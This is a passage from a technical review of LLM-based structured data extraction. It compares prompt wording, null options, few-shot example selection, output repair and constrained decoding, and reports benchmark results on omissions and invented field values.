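A null option can also cause omissions. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) cites evidence that models choose "unknown" when it is offered, even if the question has an answer, and its own tests confirmed this for the smallest models. Developers should therefore compare the fill rate and the number of omissions before and after adding a null option.

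The wording of the permission to decline also matters. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026), a study of clinical registries, instructed Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 3.5 to answer when confident and decline otherwise. That rule covers two situations. If a note never mentions smoking, the model can be fully confident that the answer is "not documented", but if a note contradicts itself about smoking, a person needs to read it. A schema with a single code for both situations doesn't record which one applies.

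### Field definitions and the rule for silence

A definition specifies what counts as an answer, but adding one can have little effect on a strong model's overall accuracy. In *From Handwriting to Structured Data*, a template with definitions and lists of permitted values improved accuracy by about 1% to 3% for the best models.

Overall accuracy can hide the fact that a prompt change helps with some fields and hurts with others. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition*, Xi, Deng and Wang (2025) asked GPT-4o to extract rare diseases, other diseases, signs (which others can observe) and symptoms (which only the patient feels) from texts about rare diseases. They then added definitions and rules against common mistakes to their basic prompt. For rare diseases, recall rose from 0.46 to 0.58 and precision stayed at roughly 0.9. For signs, recall fell from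 0.36 to 0.22 with no gain in precision. For symptoms, precision was only 0.14 even with the full prompt.

Definitions can also lead the model to extract things that are not in the text. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* gave a Llama model a list of diagnostic codes with their definitions. The model found most of the relevant symptoms, but it also overinterpreted the notes, which lowered precision. For example, it returned "cough" from a note that mentioned "congested respirations". A list that includes coughing gives the model a term to match the text against, much as the key "dose" does.

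For yes/no fields, the definition has to cover silence as well. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* gives figures for 2,000 Dutch patients who saw their family doctor with a lower respiratory infection:

| Symptom | Note records it as present | Note records it as absent | Note does not mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 75.4% | 1.4% | 23.2% |
| Sputum | 23.4% | 2.8% | 73.8% |

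A model that returns "no" whenever a note does not report sputum would record 76.6% of patients as having none, although doctors noted its absence in only 2.8%.

*Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models* avoids the false "no" by asking Llama 3 8B to list only the symptoms that are present. Its prompt includes the rule "If a patient denies something, do not include it in your answer." The list therefore leaves out both denied and unmentioned symptoms. This is enough for a study that counts symptoms, but not for one that needs to know what a doctor ruled out. A field with three possible answers needs a rule that reserves "no" for explicit denials. Murin's revision of prompt C, described earlier, comes closest to a test of such a rule.

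### Selecting examples by similarity

Few-shot examples can show the boundary between an answer and a blank instead of describing it. The simplest method is to pick them at random from a pool of labelled notes. The main alternative is nearest-neighbour selection, which *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes in its basic form. It builds a separate prompt for every new note:

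1. An embedding model converts the new note $x$ and each labelled example $d$ into vectors $\mathbf{e}_x$ and $\mathbf{e}_d$. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. The software scores each example by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(\mathbf{e}_x, \mathbf{e}_d) = \frac{\mathbf{e}_x \cdot \mathbf{e}_d}{\lVert \mathbf{e}_x \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}_d \rVert}$$

3. It keeps the $k$ examples with the highest scores.
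4. It puts them in some order, for instance with the most similar one last, and adds the new note.
5. The model generates the record.

*GPT-NER* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with random selection, using a version of GPT-3 to mark names in two standard collections of sentences, CoNLL2003 and OntoNotes 5.0. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1.

| Selection | CoNLL2003 | OntoNotes 5.0 |
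|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.0 / 68.7 / 72.6 | 58.8 / 64.4 / 61.6 |
| Similar sentences | 81.0 / 88.0 / 84.4 | 71.9 / 78.8 / 75.3 |
| Similar entities | 88.5 / 91.4 / 90.0 | 79.2 / 84.3 / 81.7 |

The third method looks for similar words because a similar sentence may not contain a name. For example, "He is a soldier" closely resembles "John is a soldier", but it has no name and so shows the model little about marking one. Wang and colleagues computed a vector for each word with a separate model trained to recognise names, then searched the pool for similar words and used the sentences containing them. On CoNLL2003, switching from random to similar sentences mainly reduced omissions, while switching from similar sentences to similar entities mainly improved precision.

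Wan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison in *GPT-RE* for relations between two named things, also with GPT-3. Many of their test pairs had no relation from the permitted list, so the correct answer for those was NULL. Each score is the F1 at the number of examples that worked best.

| | SemEval | TACRED | SciERC | ACE05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of NULL pairs | 17.4% | 79.4% | 90.2% | 95.6% |
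| Random, with balanced labels | 70.0 | 32.5 | 17.9 | 9.0 |
| Similar sentences | 79.9 | 33.5 | 21.0 | 6.3 |
| Similar sentences, with the pair named | 81.0 | 37.4 | 26.5 | 8.7 |
| Similar relations, from a trained model | 91.9 | 72.1 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| The trained model without GPT-3 | 89.9 | 69.7 | 68.5 | 70.1 |

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. In a test on 300 SemEval items, five examples chosen by the trained model gave an F1 of 83.4, while 30 examples chosen by sentence similarity, with the pair named, gave 80.3.

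The last two rows of the table make the large gains less impressive. The best selector was itself a relation extractor, trained on thousands of labelled pairs. Adding GPT-3 improved on it by at most 2.4 points, and on ACE05 the extractor did better alone. A team with enough labelled data to train this selector is no longer relying on a prompt alone, and could use the extractor directly.

Selection still matters with later models, though apparently less. *Relation Extraction Capabilities of LLMs on Clinical Text* (2026) tested four models on 500 sentences from English hospital notes:

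| Selection (F1) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.2 | 84.0 | 68.2 | 84.2 |
| Similar sentences | 84.4 | 86.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 |
| Similar relations, method from *GPT-RE* | 86.4 | 86.2 | 78.0 | 87.6 |
| Similar relations, new method | 90.6 | 90.0 | 80.4 | 90.6 |

Choosing similar sentences as examples gained 2.2 to 2.4 points for three of the models and 6.2 for GPT-4o mini, compared with 9.9 for GPT-3 on SemEval. The datasets differ, so this is only a hint that stronger models depend less on example selection. None of the four models is current. The new method gives half the weight to the sentence and half to the two named entities, using an embedding model trained on labelled clinical sentences. The task had no "no relation" option, so these scores do not measure how often models invent relations.

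### Diverse examples

Nearest neighbours may be near-duplicates of one another. Diversity-based selection tries to cover more ground with the same number of examples. *Large Language Models are Demonstration Pre-Selectors for Themselves* (2025) uses an older method from document search, maximal marginal relevance. It picks examples one at a time, and each time takes the candidate $d$ with the highest value of

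$$\lambda \cos(\mathbf{e}_x, \mathbf{e}_d) - (1-\lambda) \max_{s \in S} \cos(\mathbf{e}_d, \mathbf{e}_s)$$

where $S$ is the set already chosen and $\lambda$ sets the balance between similarity to the input and difference from the other examples.

For absent fields this can remove the most useful example. Suppose the pool for the aspirin note contains three labelled notes, with made-up similarities:

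| Labelled note | Dose | Similarity to the new note | Similarity to note A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Man, 66, chest pain, aspirin 75 mg, discharged" | 75 mg | 0.92 | – |
| B: "Man, 70, chest pain, started on aspirin, discharged" | null | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| C: "Girl, 9, broken wrist, ibuprofen 200 mg, discharged" | 200 mg | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Nearest-neighbour selection with $k = 2$ selects A and B, which show that aspirin can appear with or without a dose. Maximal marginal relevance with $\lambda = 0.5$ also selects A first. B then scores 0.45 − 0.475 = −0.025 and C scores 0.30 − 0.275 = 0.025, so C is selected second and both examples have a dose.

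Whole-text similarity barely reflects the difference between A and B. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026) makes the same criticism for relation extraction. Because sentence vectors often capture irrelevant context, the paper compares only the words that connect the two entities grammatically, and requires diversity among those patterns. *Enhancing Scientific Named Entity Recognition via Large Language Models* (2026) combines similarity with diversity in entity types and sentence structure. Diversity probably helps most with unusual schemas. *ALLabel* (2025) cites a finding that diversity and coverage are crucial when the model does not know the set of output symbols, as with a hospital's in-house codes.

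### Examples with an empty answer

A negative example is one whose correct answer is empty. In a schema with several fields, a note can be negative for one field and positive for another, as with note B, which names a drug but gives no dose.

When every example has a filled answer, a value follows the key each time, which adds to completion pressure. Wang and colleagues show a prompt whose only example marks Columbus as a location. Given the headline "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17", GPT-3 marked Hendrix as a location. One output cannot prove that the filled example caused the error, and Wang and colleagues saw such errors with other prompts that contained examples.

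Random selection often produces prompts without negative examples. If a share $q$ of the labelled notes lacks a dose, the probability that $k$ random examples all contain one is $(1-q)^k$. With $q$ = 20% and four examples, 41% of prompts have no negative example. A developer can prevent this by reserving places for both kinds of note, such as two for the nearest notes with a dose and two for the nearest without one.

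Wang and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour selection did worse than random selection when the prompt had only two or four examples. They explain that the neighbours of a sentence without names usually contain no names either, so the prompt may have only negative examples, which don't show the model how to mark a name. In their illustration, GPT-3 made up its own format and inserted "[Organization Entity]" after "Japan", in a sentence that named no organisation. Including a JSON schema in the prompt should reduce this problem, because the schema shows the format regardless of the examples.

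The results from *GPT-RE* suggest that negative examples also have to be relevant. About 90% of the SciERC pool is NULL, so sentence similarity probably retrieved mostly NULL examples. F1 was only 21 with those examples, compared with 69 with examples chosen by the trained selector. Wan and colleagues found that the trained selector was also the most robust when they added NULL pairs to the test, but GPT-3 still assigned relations to NULL pairs more often than the trained extractor did. They suggest that many such pairs do have a relation, but not one on the list. For a closed list, an "other" option might catch some of these errors.

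They also had GPT-3 write an explanation for each example, including why a NULL pair fits none of the listed relations. On SemEval with 15 examples, the explanations raised F1 from 77.5 to 79.9 with the selector that used sentence similarity with the pair named, but only from 91.1 to 91.8 with the trained selector.

More recently, *Deriving Real-World Evidence from Non-English Electronic Medical Records* (Meretukov, Grechukhina and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 positive and negative examples for each field, plus one fully annotated patient, to reduce hallucination in real Russian breast cancer records. The model and the oncologists agreed on the date of a local recurrence for 94.8% of 366 patients, but for 346 patients both had left the field blank. Both gave a date for only four patients and, judging from these figures, the dates matched for just one.

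In the remaining 16 cases, only one of the two gave a date, so the model filled at most 16 of 362 absent fields, or 4.4%. This rate is low, but nobody can tell how much the negative examples contributed without a run that omitted them.

### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts compared

Xi and colleagues found that well-chosen examples mainly reduced omissions, and that random examples helped much less. For ordinary diseases, recall rose from 0.22 with the full zero-shot prompt to 0.51 with the best examples, while the best precision was about 0.55 in both conditions. For rare diseases, recall rose from 0.58 to 0.70.

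No selection method improved on the zero-shot F1 of 0.23 for symptoms, the field with the most false positives. The collection has only 396 symptom mentions in 1,041 documents, so at least 62% of the documents contain none, and the model had many opportunities to fill an absent field. However, many of the false positives were terms such as "fatigue" or "nausea" that the annotators considered out of scope. A comparison with gold nulls would count these as invented, although the documents may well mention them. Low precision can therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as a symptom as well as invention.

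Jain, Annambhotla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Framework for Structured Biomarker Extraction*, found little benefit from adding examples to the prompt when extracting data from 532 breast cancer pathology reports. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and told the models to write "not reported" for missing values. Gemini's F1 for HER2, a protein that guides treatment, fell from 54.3 without examples to 43.6 with them, but rose to 85.6 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step evidence. GPT-4.1 nano had exactly the same scores with and without examples on every field, which is surprising and may indicate an error in the experiment.

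Jain and colleagues treat low precision as a warning sign of hallucination, which they did not measure directly. GPT-4o mini's precision for HER2 was below 60% without examples. But a wrong "positive" lowers precision equally whether the report gave no HER2 status or stated "negative". Their code also entered "not reported" whenever it could not read a reply, so an unreadable reply counted as correct if the report gave no value.

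In a third study, *Problem Solved?*, Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025) extracted fields such as registration numbers and signers' names from forms with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. When the raw output was scored by exact match, average F1 was 0.65 without examples and 0.58 with five. But when they searched all 432 combinations of settings, the best ones for GPT-4o and Llama 3 used five examples, together with cleaned output and a scorer that accepted near matches.

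This suggests that the examples partly changed the form of the answers, such as how the model wrote dates. For these two models, the best setup without examples scored about 1.5 points lower, so the examples made little difference.

None of the three studies reports a fill rate with and without examples. Their results support using examples to reduce omissions in some fields, but do not show that examples reduce invention.

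### Costs, and whether the sensitivity moves

Each example makes the prompt longer and more expensive. Xi and colleagues calculated that a GPT-4o query about rare diseases cost 0.19 cents without examples and 0.64 cents with four, at April 2025 prices, while F1 rose from 0.70 to 0.76. Beyond eight examples, gains were negligible. Their texts were short, but four solved examples of a hundred-page contract would add four hundred pages to the prompt, and longer inputs may increase the model's reliance on prior knowledge.

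Nearest-neighbour selection may also make it harder to notice when the model copies values from an example into its output. It tends to select notes about the same complaint and drug, so a copied dose will look plausible. In the pool above, the nearest neighbour of the aspirin note contains "75 mg", a common dose of aspirin.

Examples might make the output less sensitive to the instruction, because they can clarify what the wording leaves unclear. But the output also varies with the choice of examples, which changed F1 by 17 points on CoNLL2003 with GPT-3 and by 6 points on the clinical sentences with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The order of the examples matters too, according to a 2022 study by Lu and others that Wan and colleagues cite.

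Nearest-neighbour selection also makes each record depend on the labelled pool. If someone adds a note to the pool, the same prompt template can produce a different record for an earlier patient. Xi and colleagues tested one method that limits this variation by grouping similar inputs and giving every input in a group the same examples. It was the best method for signs but slightly worse than selecting examples for each input separately for the other types.

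These studies changed the examples but not the instruction, so they cannot show whether examples reduce sensitivity to the instruction's wording. A hospital could test this by running three instructions on the same notes, first without examples and then with each of three sets of examples. If the records differ less between instructions when examples are included, the examples have reduced sensitivity to wording. If those records differ more between example sets than between instructions, the output depends more on the choice of examples than on the wording.

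### Automatic prompt optimisation

Software can search for a good prompt by generating candidate instructions or sets of examples, scoring each on labelled notes and keeping the best. A language model often writes the next candidates. Murin's procedure was a small version of this, in which GPT-5.4 rewrote a prompt to reduce disagreements.

The prompt chosen by an automated search depends on the score used. Maximising F1 can favour prompts that encourage guessing, since guesses can raise F1. A developer who cares about invented values should include the fill rate in the score and test the final prompt on notes the search did not use.

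The search doesn't have to be exhaustive. Colakoglu and colleagues raised average F1 from 0.65 to 0.79 in 12 experiments by changing one setting at a time. Trying all 432 combinations reached 0.80 and used about 36 times as many tokens. Much of the gain came from cleaning the output and scoring it more leniently, not from the prompt.

The best settings did not carry over fully between models. GPT-3.5 did best without examples, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 did best with five. GPT-4o also did better with plain text from character recognition, while the other two did better with text that had formatting marks. These comparisons tested whole setups rather than optimised wording, but Usman also found a difference between models. The instruction that stopped Phi-4 from inventing reactions had no effect on GPT-5.5. A team that changes models should therefore measure fill rate and omissions again, even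 if the prompt stays the same.

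## Output parsing and constrained decoding

With any prompt, software can either parse and repair the finished reply or restrict generation so that only valid output is possible. Both methods save replies that would otherwise be useless, but they can also replace a correct blank with an invented value if the schema does not permit blanks.

### From reply to record

Suppose a model returns this for the aspirin note:

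```
Here is the record:
{"age": "71", "smoker": "No", "drug": "aspirin", "dose": null,}
```

Ordinary code can process it in five steps:

1. It finds the JSON, for instance by searching for the first and last curly bracket, and drops the sentence in front.
2. It tries to parse the JSON. A strict parser rejects it because of the comma before the closing bracket.
3. It repairs the text by deleting the comma, then parses it again.
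4. It validates the result against the schema. The age is a string instead of a number and "No" has a capital letter, so the code converts both. The follow-up date is missing, which it cannot fix.
5. It retries, sending the note to the model again with an error message about the missing field.

The invented "no" for smoker passes every step.

How much repair can achieve depends on why outputs fail. Ferguson and colleagues sorted the 103 invalid outputs in their main test by cause. In 41 cases the model returned nothing, and in 31 the JSON had a comma before a closing bracket. Another 20 came from ten credit agreements that exceeded Claude's page limit and so failed with both Claude models. Nine outputs broke off early, and two requests were too long for the model. Deleting a comma is safe, but closing the brackets of an output that broke off is riskier. If code then enters null for the fields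 the model never reached, they look like fields that are absent from the document.

A second model call can also repair malformed output. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Haiku reformat replies that did not parse, which improved the scores for JSON. On one set of arithmetic problems, 60% of Haiku's own JSON replies were unparseable. But a model can change a value while fixing the punctuation, so code is safer for simple repairs.

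### A working case: the perovskite database

PERLA is a database of perovskite solar cells that updates itself from newly published papers. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström et al., 2026) describes how it extracts each cell's materials, processing steps and performance. The schema is a Pydantic model, which is Python code that defines the structure of the data and can check records against it. For example, a voltage must have a number and a unit of V or mV, and the device architecture must come from a fixed list.

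The software calls Claude Sonnet 4 at temperature zero through a function-calling interface, which should ensure valid JSON. If the output still fails the Pydantic check, the software retries up to three times. It adds the previous errors to the request because the same request at temperature zero would usually produce the same faulty output. Valid records then go through further checks, including a search of the paper for each number.

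Shabih and colleagues tested the model's output on 20 papers describing 101 cells, before these further checks were applied. Precision was above 0.9 in every category of field but lower for some individual fields. It was 0.79 for the duration of a processing step, which can be wrong even when its number and unit are valid.

Retries can lead a model to invent values when the schema is too strict. Suppose the dose field accepts only a string and the model correctly returns null. The validator rejects the record with an error stating that a string is required, and the easiest way for the model to satisfy the validator is to invent a dose such as "81 mg". This kind of conflict arose in Usman's test of Phi-4, described earlier, when the model followed an instruction not to guess by putting null in fields that did not permit it. A developer can avoid the problem by permitting null in the schema,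 and can look for it by counting the values that first appear after a retry.

### Blocking tokens during generation

Constrained decoding makes most repairs unnecessary because the model cannot produce invalid output in the first place. Software called an engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid. Before each token, the engine uses the grammar and the output so far to find the set $A_i$ of tokens that can still lead to a valid record. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

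$$q(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i}) = \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid X, P, y_{<i}) \; \mathbb{1}[y_i \in A_i]}{\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_{a \in A_i} p_\theta(a \mid X, P, y_{<i})$$

The symbols are the same as in the generation formula at the start, and $q$ is the new probability. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls $\alpha_i$ the feasible mass, which is the total probability that the model assigned to permitted tokens before the engine applied the constraint.

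Once the model has opened the quotation mark in the smoker field, the engine allows only tokens that can begin "yes", "no" or "not documented". If the model then generates "no", the engine allows either a closing quotation mark or a token that continues "not documented". The model's probabilities still determine which permitted answer it gives, so the engine does not prevent an invented "no".

At temperature zero, the constraint changes the output only if it forbids the model's most probable token at some step. An engine that enforces exactly the schema therefore leaves output unchanged if it is already valid. The results of a small test in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) are consistent with this. Of five models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, only Qwen3 4B produced valid output on all 14 tasks without a constraint. Its accuracy was 1.000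 unconstrained and 0.999 or 1.000 constrained, depending on the engine.

Constrained decoding can be fast. In Chavan's test, the engine XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average. A third engine, Guidance, can even speed up generation by inserting tokens without running the model when the grammar permits only one continuation, such as the next field name.

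### When the constraint forces a value

A constraint can force an invention even when the model is fairly sure that a field should be empty. Suppose the model has reached the dose field of the aspirin record and gives these made-up probabilities, treating each value as a single token:

| Value | Model's probability | After the schema forbids null |
|---|---|---|
| null | 0.80 | 0 |
| "81 mg" | 0.12 | 0.60 |
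| "325 mg" | 0.08 | 0.40 |

The feasible mass is 0.20, so rescaling multiplies the probability of each dose by five. The model assigned 80% of its probability to the right answer, but the schema excludes that answer, so the database is certain to receive an invented dose. A confidence check that uses the rescaled probabilities would also score "81 mg" at 0.60 instead of 0.12. If the software can record the feasible mass, a low number at the start of a value is a useful warning that the schema may have excluded the model's most probable answer.

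Developers can fix this by making the field nullable. In JSON Schema, they list both "string" and "null" as permitted types, and add an option such as "not documented" to closed lists. The field can still be required, because "required" means only that the key must be present. With null permitted, the engine blocks none of the three values in the table, and null keeps its probability of 0.80.

The schema and the prompt also need to use the same notation for a missing value. In the earlier example of completion pressure, the model gave null a probability of 0.40, "81 mg" 0.30, "not documented" 0.18 and "325 mg" 0.12. Suppose the schema accepts null or a number with a unit, but not the string "not documented". If the software discarded every output with "not documented" and sampled again, null would have a probability of 0.49 and "81 mg" 0.37. With constrained decoding, the model has already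 opened a quotation mark by the time the engine blocks "not documented", so null is no longer possible and all of the blocked probability goes to the two doses. "81 mg" rises to 0.43 and null stays at 0.40. An instruction to use null for missing doses would reduce this risk.

Nullable fields help only if the model uses them. Usman repeated the test with social media posts that had no visible replies, this time with a grammar that enforced the form. When the form did not permit blanks, five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials. When the form permitted blanks, each model invented a reaction in all 40 trials and never left the mood, themes or sample reaction blank. The models used "insufficient evidence" 12 times, but only in a field for the level of controversy, after they had invented the rest. For these models, the schema was not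 the only cause of the inventions.

An enforced grammar also removes a model's ability to refuse. In the strict form, Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided inventing reactions by answering in prose, which an enforced grammar would have blocked. In the customer support task, Claude Opus 4.8 returned JSON with a status of "insufficient_data" instead of the requested fields. Usman suggests that developers train models to give this kind of refusal, since software can read it, but a grammar compiled from the original schema would block it too. The enforced test did not include the Claude models, so it does not show what they would have returned instead.

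A program can find the riskiest fields before anyone runs a model. Usman recommends flagging every required field whose closed list of values has no option for missing information.

### Schemas that engines reject or only partly enforce

Constrained decoding works only if the engine can handle the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested four open engines and the services of OpenAI and Google on 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software. As *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) points out, JSONSchemaBench mainly measures which schemas work and how fast, not whether the content is right.

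OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of schemas with 100 to 500 fields, but every output for those was valid. Google's service supported fewer than 1%. The open engines accepted 47% to 69%, but failed to produce valid output for 31% to 94% of the schemas they accepted, sometimes because they timed out. These figures are from January 2025, and the services may accept more schemas now.

Geng and colleagues also distinguish two ways an engine can get a schema wrong. It can be over-constrained and block valid output, possibly including a permitted null, or under-constrained and let invalid output through. On the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories, XGrammar was under-constrained in 38 and Guidance in one. Developers should therefore validate the output, as PERLA does, even when an engine is supposed to guarantee that it follows the schema.

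In Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark from February 2026, constrained decoding surprisingly yielded fewer valid outputs than prompting, mostly because providers rejected one of the schemas. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 extractions (51%) produced valid outputs. When they repeated all 210 with the structured output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which use constrained decoding, only 77 (37%) did. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 of the 30 lost outputs in prompt mode.

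For the documents other than résumés, the published figures add up to 604 correct fields across all models in prompt mode and 608 in structured mode. In structured mode, the two Claude models lost all their correct fields on research papers, while GPT-5.2 rose from 6% to 51% of fields correct and GPT-5 from 0% to 32%. The GPT models had often returned nothing in prompt mode. Neither mode produced any valid output for the financial filings, whose schema has 369 fields.

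On credit agreements, however, the share of fields that GPT-5 got right fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. Ferguson and colleagues describe this as a loss of accuracy in valid outputs, but the figure alone does not show that, because an invalid output counts as 13 wrong fields. The test had only ten credit agreements, and the drop amounts to 22 of 130 fields. Two invalid outputs would account for about that many, even if accuracy on the other eight agreements stayed the same. The comparison also changed two things at once, since structured mode both enforced the schema and moved it out of the prompt.

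The paper does not test its conjectured explanations. One is that tracking the grammar takes up capacity the model needs to attend to the document. This seems doubtful, at least as a literal description, because the engine that tracks the grammar is separate software and uses none of the model's capacity. Another is that the constraint prevents a model from skipping a difficult part of the schema, so it may reach its output limit before it has filled every required field. This is more plausible, since a model that cannot skip a field has to generate something for it.

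### Fewer failed outputs, more wrong values

Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, tested constraints on schemas small enough for the engine to accept. They gave 22 open-weight models and GPT-4o 995 synthetic workplace messages, such as support tickets and sick-leave requests, with five to nine values to extract from a typical message. Their five strategies differ in whether the prompt contains the schema and an example, and in whether the software enforces any valid JSON, the full schema or nothing. The table adds up the results for all models:

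| Schema in prompt | Format enforced | Fully correct records | Value mistakes | Missing keys or values | Failed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any JSON | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| No | Full schema | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |
| Yes | None | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
| Yes | Any JSON | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Yes | Full schema | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |

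When the schema was already in the prompt, also enforcing it during decoding cut failed outputs from 1,597 to 18. But value mistakes, which include wrong values and extra keys, rose from 14,171 to 20,652, and the number of fully correct records fell slightly. Enforcing the schema cannot replace describing it in the prompt. In the second row, where the schema was enforced without a description, the records had the right form but twice as many value mistakes as when the schema was in the prompt but not enforced.

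Some of the increase in mistakes may come from how they were counted. An output that fails completely has no values to mark as wrong, and the Phi-3 family accounted for an unusually large share of these failures. If each of the 1,579 rescued outputs had four mistakes, those mistakes would explain nearly the whole increase.

The constraint also worsened results for models that rarely produced unreadable output. For the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, fully correct records fell from 433 to 364, although all but one of its unconstrained outputs had been readable. For GPT-4o, records with at least one error rose from 473 to 555. DeepSeek-R1 usually reasons in text before it answers, and requiring JSON from the first token would prevent this. That may explain part of its decline, but not GPT-4o's, because GPT-4o has no separate reasoning step.

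Tenckhoff and colleagues designed the messages to contain every value that the schema requests. A null in the output is therefore always an omission, and the benchmark cannot measure how often a constraint makes models fill absent fields. It even favours strategies that encourage models to fill every field. On real notes with many absent fields, these strategies could lead models to invent values.

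### Do format limits harm reasoning?

The debate about whether structured output makes models less accurate began with reasoning tasks. Tam and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, arithmetic problems and puzzles that involved joining the last letters of several words or tracking objects that people swapped. Accuracy was usually lowest in JSON mode, a setting that enforces valid JSON but not a particular schema. On classification tasks, JSON mode matched or beat free text, and it clearly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy in choosing among 49 diagnoses.

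One cause was the order of the fields. On the last-letter puzzles, GPT-3.5 in JSON mode always wrote the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before doing any reasoning. Enforcing a schema can correct the order. With a full schema, GPT-4o mini scored 91.7% on the arithmetic problems, compared with 87.0% in JSON mode and 94.6% in free text. On the last-letter puzzles, the full schema scored highest.

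Will Kurt's rebuttal, as summarised by Geng and colleagues, blamed the losses on poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues used Kurt's prompts for the same three tasks and placed a reasoning field before the answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, all four open engines did at least as well as free generation. On the arithmetic problems, accuracy was 80.1% with free generation and 81.6% to 83.8% with the engines.

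More recent evidence points the other way. Reddy and colleagues separated the effect of describing the format from the effect of enforcing it, using 500 harder mathematics problems. Four of their six models illustrate the pattern:

| Accuracy (%) | Plain prompt | JSON described in prompt | JSON described and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 |
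| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 |

Describing the format lowered scores by at most 5.2 points for any model, while enforcing it lowered them by another 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues attribute the loss from enforcement to low feasible mass, meaning that the model assigns little probability to the tokens the format allows. When the model would otherwise begin with a sentence, the engine forces it to begin with a bracket, and the tokens that follow depend on this unlikely beginning.

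The choice of schema may explain much of the conflict with Geng and colleagues. In Reddy and colleagues' illustrative example, the model has to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 using a schema that contains only an answer field. The constrained model returned 27, the intermediate value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14. A reasoning field would have given the model room for the last step.

In extraction, this matters most for fields that require inference, such as an age the model must calculate from two dates. A schema can allow for the intermediate steps by placing an evidence field before the value field.

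Two 2026 tests of small models reached different conclusions about constraints. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on short reasoning tasks. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. With prompting alone, however, many of the correct answers were in malformed JSON, so the share of outputs that were both correct and valid barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%. One of the three models gave more correct answers with the constraint.

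Ray's second task is closer to extraction. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a calendar entry with a title, date, time, duration, attendee and topic. All 200 outputs were valid with or without the constraint, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the engine enforced the schema. Of the 104 incorrect entries, 102 had only the duration wrong. In one, a 30-minute meeting became 180 minutes. Validation would not trigger a retry for this error, because 180 is a valid duration.

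Something besides blocking invalid JSON must have contributed to this drop, since the unconstrained outputs were already valid and an exact constraint would have left them unchanged at temperature zero. For example, the prompt or the sampling may have differed, or the engine may also have fixed the order of the fields or the spaces between them. Developers should compare the extracted values with and without the engine, even if every output is valid.

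In Chavan's test, by contrast, constraints raised average accuracy for all four models that had produced some invalid output. Llama 3.2 1B's average rose from 0.77 to 0.99 with XGrammar. Part of the gain came from correcting types. Two models had returned prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", and scored zero until the engine forced them to return numbers. A line of code in the validation step could have made the same correction. The constraint did not help Qwen3 0.6B with a task that required both a web search and an email, because the schema accepted output with only one action and the model returned only the search. Llama 3.2 1B returned both actions and got full marks even though the text of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", because the scorer checked only that the field was present. With only 14 handmade tasks, one task can change a model's average by 0.07.

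*Lot Machine* (2026) evaluates constrained decoding on real auction catalogues. Accuracy improved slightly for most models, but InternVL3.5's score fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Compressed models running locally produced no valid JSON from the prompt alone, so they needed constrained decoding.

Letting the model answer freely first can keep the benefits of a constraint without its drawbacks. Reddy and colleagues have the model write an unconstrained draft, add the draft to the input, and then generate the final output under the constraint. Because the draft already contains the solution, the required format becomes a more natural continuation and the feasible mass rises. Across six models and four sets of problems, average accuracy was 43.5%, compared with 32.9% for ordinary constrained decoding. The largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, improved from 86.4% to 95.2% on arithmetic problems. The method requires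 a second generation step for every input.

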